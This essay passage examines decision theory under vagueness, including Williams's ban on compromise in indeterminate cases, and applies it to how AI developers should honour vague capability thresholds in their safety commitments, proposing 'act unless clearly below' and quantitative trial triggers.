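A clearly permissible act can still be better than a borderline one. If someone has promised to bring a blue object and can choose between a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork, he should bring the spoon. Williams explains that a good person prefers a reliable way of doing right, and makes an arbitrary judgement only when there isn't one. He also thinks people naturally feel uneasy after such a judgement, since a person who decides that he did promise must admit that he nearly decided otherwise.

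### When ignorance favours a compromise and indeterminacy forbids it

The clearest practical difference between the theories concerns hedging. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, describes a patient who is a borderline case between alive and dead. A doctor can give an expensive treatment that works well, a cheap one that works moderately well, or no treatment. Money spent on a dead patient could have helped someone else. The values in this table are invented to fit his example.

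| Treatment | Value if the patient is alive | Value if the patient is dead | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 100 | −60 | 20 |
| Cheap | 70 | −10 | 30 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the patient is definitely alive or definitely dead and the doctor doesn't know which, she should average the two columns. The cheap treatment is then the best choice because it helps a living patient a good deal and wastes little on a dead one. An epistemicist would give the same advice about a borderline patient if she thought the odds were even.

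Suppose instead that the doctor knows all the medical facts and they leave it indeterminate whether the patient is alive. Williams then lets her choose only an option that is best on at least one acceptable way of drawing the line between life and death. The expensive treatment is best if the line counts the patient as alive, and no treatment is best if it doesn't. The cheap treatment is never best, so she may not choose it, even though it has the highest average value.

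The same reasoning applies to the contract that pays $100 if system 56 is AGI. A judge who thinks there is a hidden answer can multiply $100 by the probability that the system is AGI and pay about $52. On Williams's approach she has to pay $0 or $100, because each of the 31 cutoffs gives one of those two amounts. He proposes that people choose at random in proportion to the number of acceptable readings on each side, so she would pay $100 with a probability of 16/31 and average about $52 over many such cases.

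Williams does not let her toss a coin, though, even one weighted to give the same odds. On every cutoff, tossing a coin is worse than making the payment that cutoff favours. He admits it is puzzling to allow an arbitrary choice and forbid a coin toss, but he doesn't think it is wrong. By making up her own mind, she commits herself to a reading instead of trying to stay neutral, as she would by tossing a coin.

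That commitment matters when several choices are connected. In Williams's main example, a selfish man is about to enter a machine, and it is indeterminate whether he will be the person who comes out. He pays $100 for an investment that will make that person rich, then accepts $50 to cancel it. Investing makes sense if he will be that person and cancelling makes sense if he won't, but together the choices leave him $50 poorer on either reading. To avoid such losses, Williams requires people to stick with the readings on which their earlier choices made sense.

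The conclusion that the doctor must not compromise is hard to accept, and Williams presents his model as a way of making such choices rational without claiming to have proved it correct. Bales (2017) gives a counterexample to two existing accounts of when someone should choose an option that is only indeterminately permissible, and proposes two alternatives. In practice, the doctor would also need to know whether she was facing ignorance or indeterminacy, and epistemicists think that every apparent case of indeterminacy is a case of ignorance. If she isn't sure which theory is right, she can't use Williams's rule to decide how much weight to give each.

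### Safety commitments and capability thresholds

AI companies have made promises that depend on vague thresholds. Anthropic's policy in 2025 called for stricter safeguards once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On 22 May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards, which included tighter security for the model and filters against dangerous requests. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, as it had done for earlier models.

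OpenAI's April 2025 framework also referred to "meaningful" help for novices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds, but lets them choose the wording.

Anthropic mostly lacked facts, since it did not know how much Opus 4 would help a novice. But people could disagree about "significantly" even if they knew the facts. Suppose a careful trial found that 8% of novices completed a difficult step without a model and 12% completed it with one. Some people would call that a significant improvement because the success rate rose by half. Others would say it isn't, because 88% still failed.

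Someone who cares only about preventing an attack doesn't need to settle what "significantly" means. The extra danger is the same on every reading of the word, so she can compare it directly with the cost of each set of safeguards, and she may well choose an intermediate set. Williams's ban on compromise applies when people care about the vague matter itself, as the doctor cares whether her patient is alive. It doesn't apply here, because the best choice is the same on every reading.

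A company that has promised to act at a threshold does have such a concern, because it should keep its word. Williams points out that a promise is as vague as its wording, as when a contract requires someone to install a water pipe "safely". If the company released the model in the trial without the promised safeguards, it would be unclear whether it had broken its promise, and the theories would disagree about whether anyone could blame it. But the company can avoid the question by applying the safeguards, which keeps the promise on every reading, as Anthropic in effect did.

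The choice of theory could matter if the safeguards were expensive. Suppose a company has promised to apply them to any AGI, and its best system is number 45, which counts as AGI on 5 of the 31 cutoffs. Suppose also that breaking the promise would be ten times as bad as paying for the safeguards. An epistemicist who gives the cutoffs equal odds should apply the safeguards, because the expected harm of leaving them off is 10 × 5/31, or about 1.6 times their cost. The company would leave them off with a probability of 26/31, or about 84%, if it followed Williams's rule of choosing at random, because 26 of the cutoffs favour doing so.

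The rule has a serious weakness because it counts how many readings favour an act but ignores how much is at stake on each. If breaking the promise were a thousand times as bad as paying for the safeguards, the probability would still be 84%. Williams's later remarks about reliable ways of doing right would favour the safeguards, but they add a preference for clear cases to the original rule.

### "Act unless clearly below"

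Anthropic's decision suggests a general rule of applying the safeguards unless a model is clearly below the threshold. Williams mentions a similar principle in ethics, that if it is wrong to bring something about, it may also be wrong to bring about a situation that isn't definitely free of it.

This rule makes the choice of theory irrelevant in the middle of the borderline region. If the threshold is AGI, an epistemicist applies the safeguards to system 56 because nobody can know that it falls short. A supervaluationist applies them because the system falls short on only some of the cutoffs, and a degree theorist applies them because "system 56 is AGI" is not wholly false. A contextualist applies them because some reasonable standard counts the system as AGI.

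But "clearly" is also vague, so the dispute moves to a system further down the row, perhaps to whether system 43 is clearly below the threshold. Endicott uses the million raves to make the same objection to default rules in law. A rule that acquits the organiser in every borderline case doesn't settle every verdict, because the judge can't say exactly where the borderline cases begin.

Moving the dispute is still worthwhile if leaving off needed safeguards is much worse than applying unnecessary ones. A company that wrongly treats system 43 as clearly not AGI leaves off safeguards that only 3 of the 31 cutoffs call for. If the rule required safeguards only for systems that were clearly AGI, the company could leave them off system 70, even though 30 of the 31 cutoffs call for them.

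To be sure of following the rule, the company could leave a wider margin and apply the safeguards from number 26 up. On the epistemicist's figures, people can know that they know a system falls short only up to number 25. A supervaluationist who follows Cobreros can agree, because Cobreros's version of supervaluationism gives the same figure.

A wider margin doesn't protect the rule from commercial pressure. A company that released system 42 without safeguards can argue that system 43 is barely more capable, then say the same about system 44 a few months later. To prevent this, the company needs a trigger that leaves less room for argument. It could promise to apply the safeguards if novices in a specified trial do at least 1.2 times as well with the model as without it, or if nobody has run the trial. Under that rule, the model that raised the success rate from 8% to 12% would need safeguards.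 Someone would still have to justify choosing 1.2 over 1.1 or 1.3, based on the cost of the safeguards and the danger of going without them.
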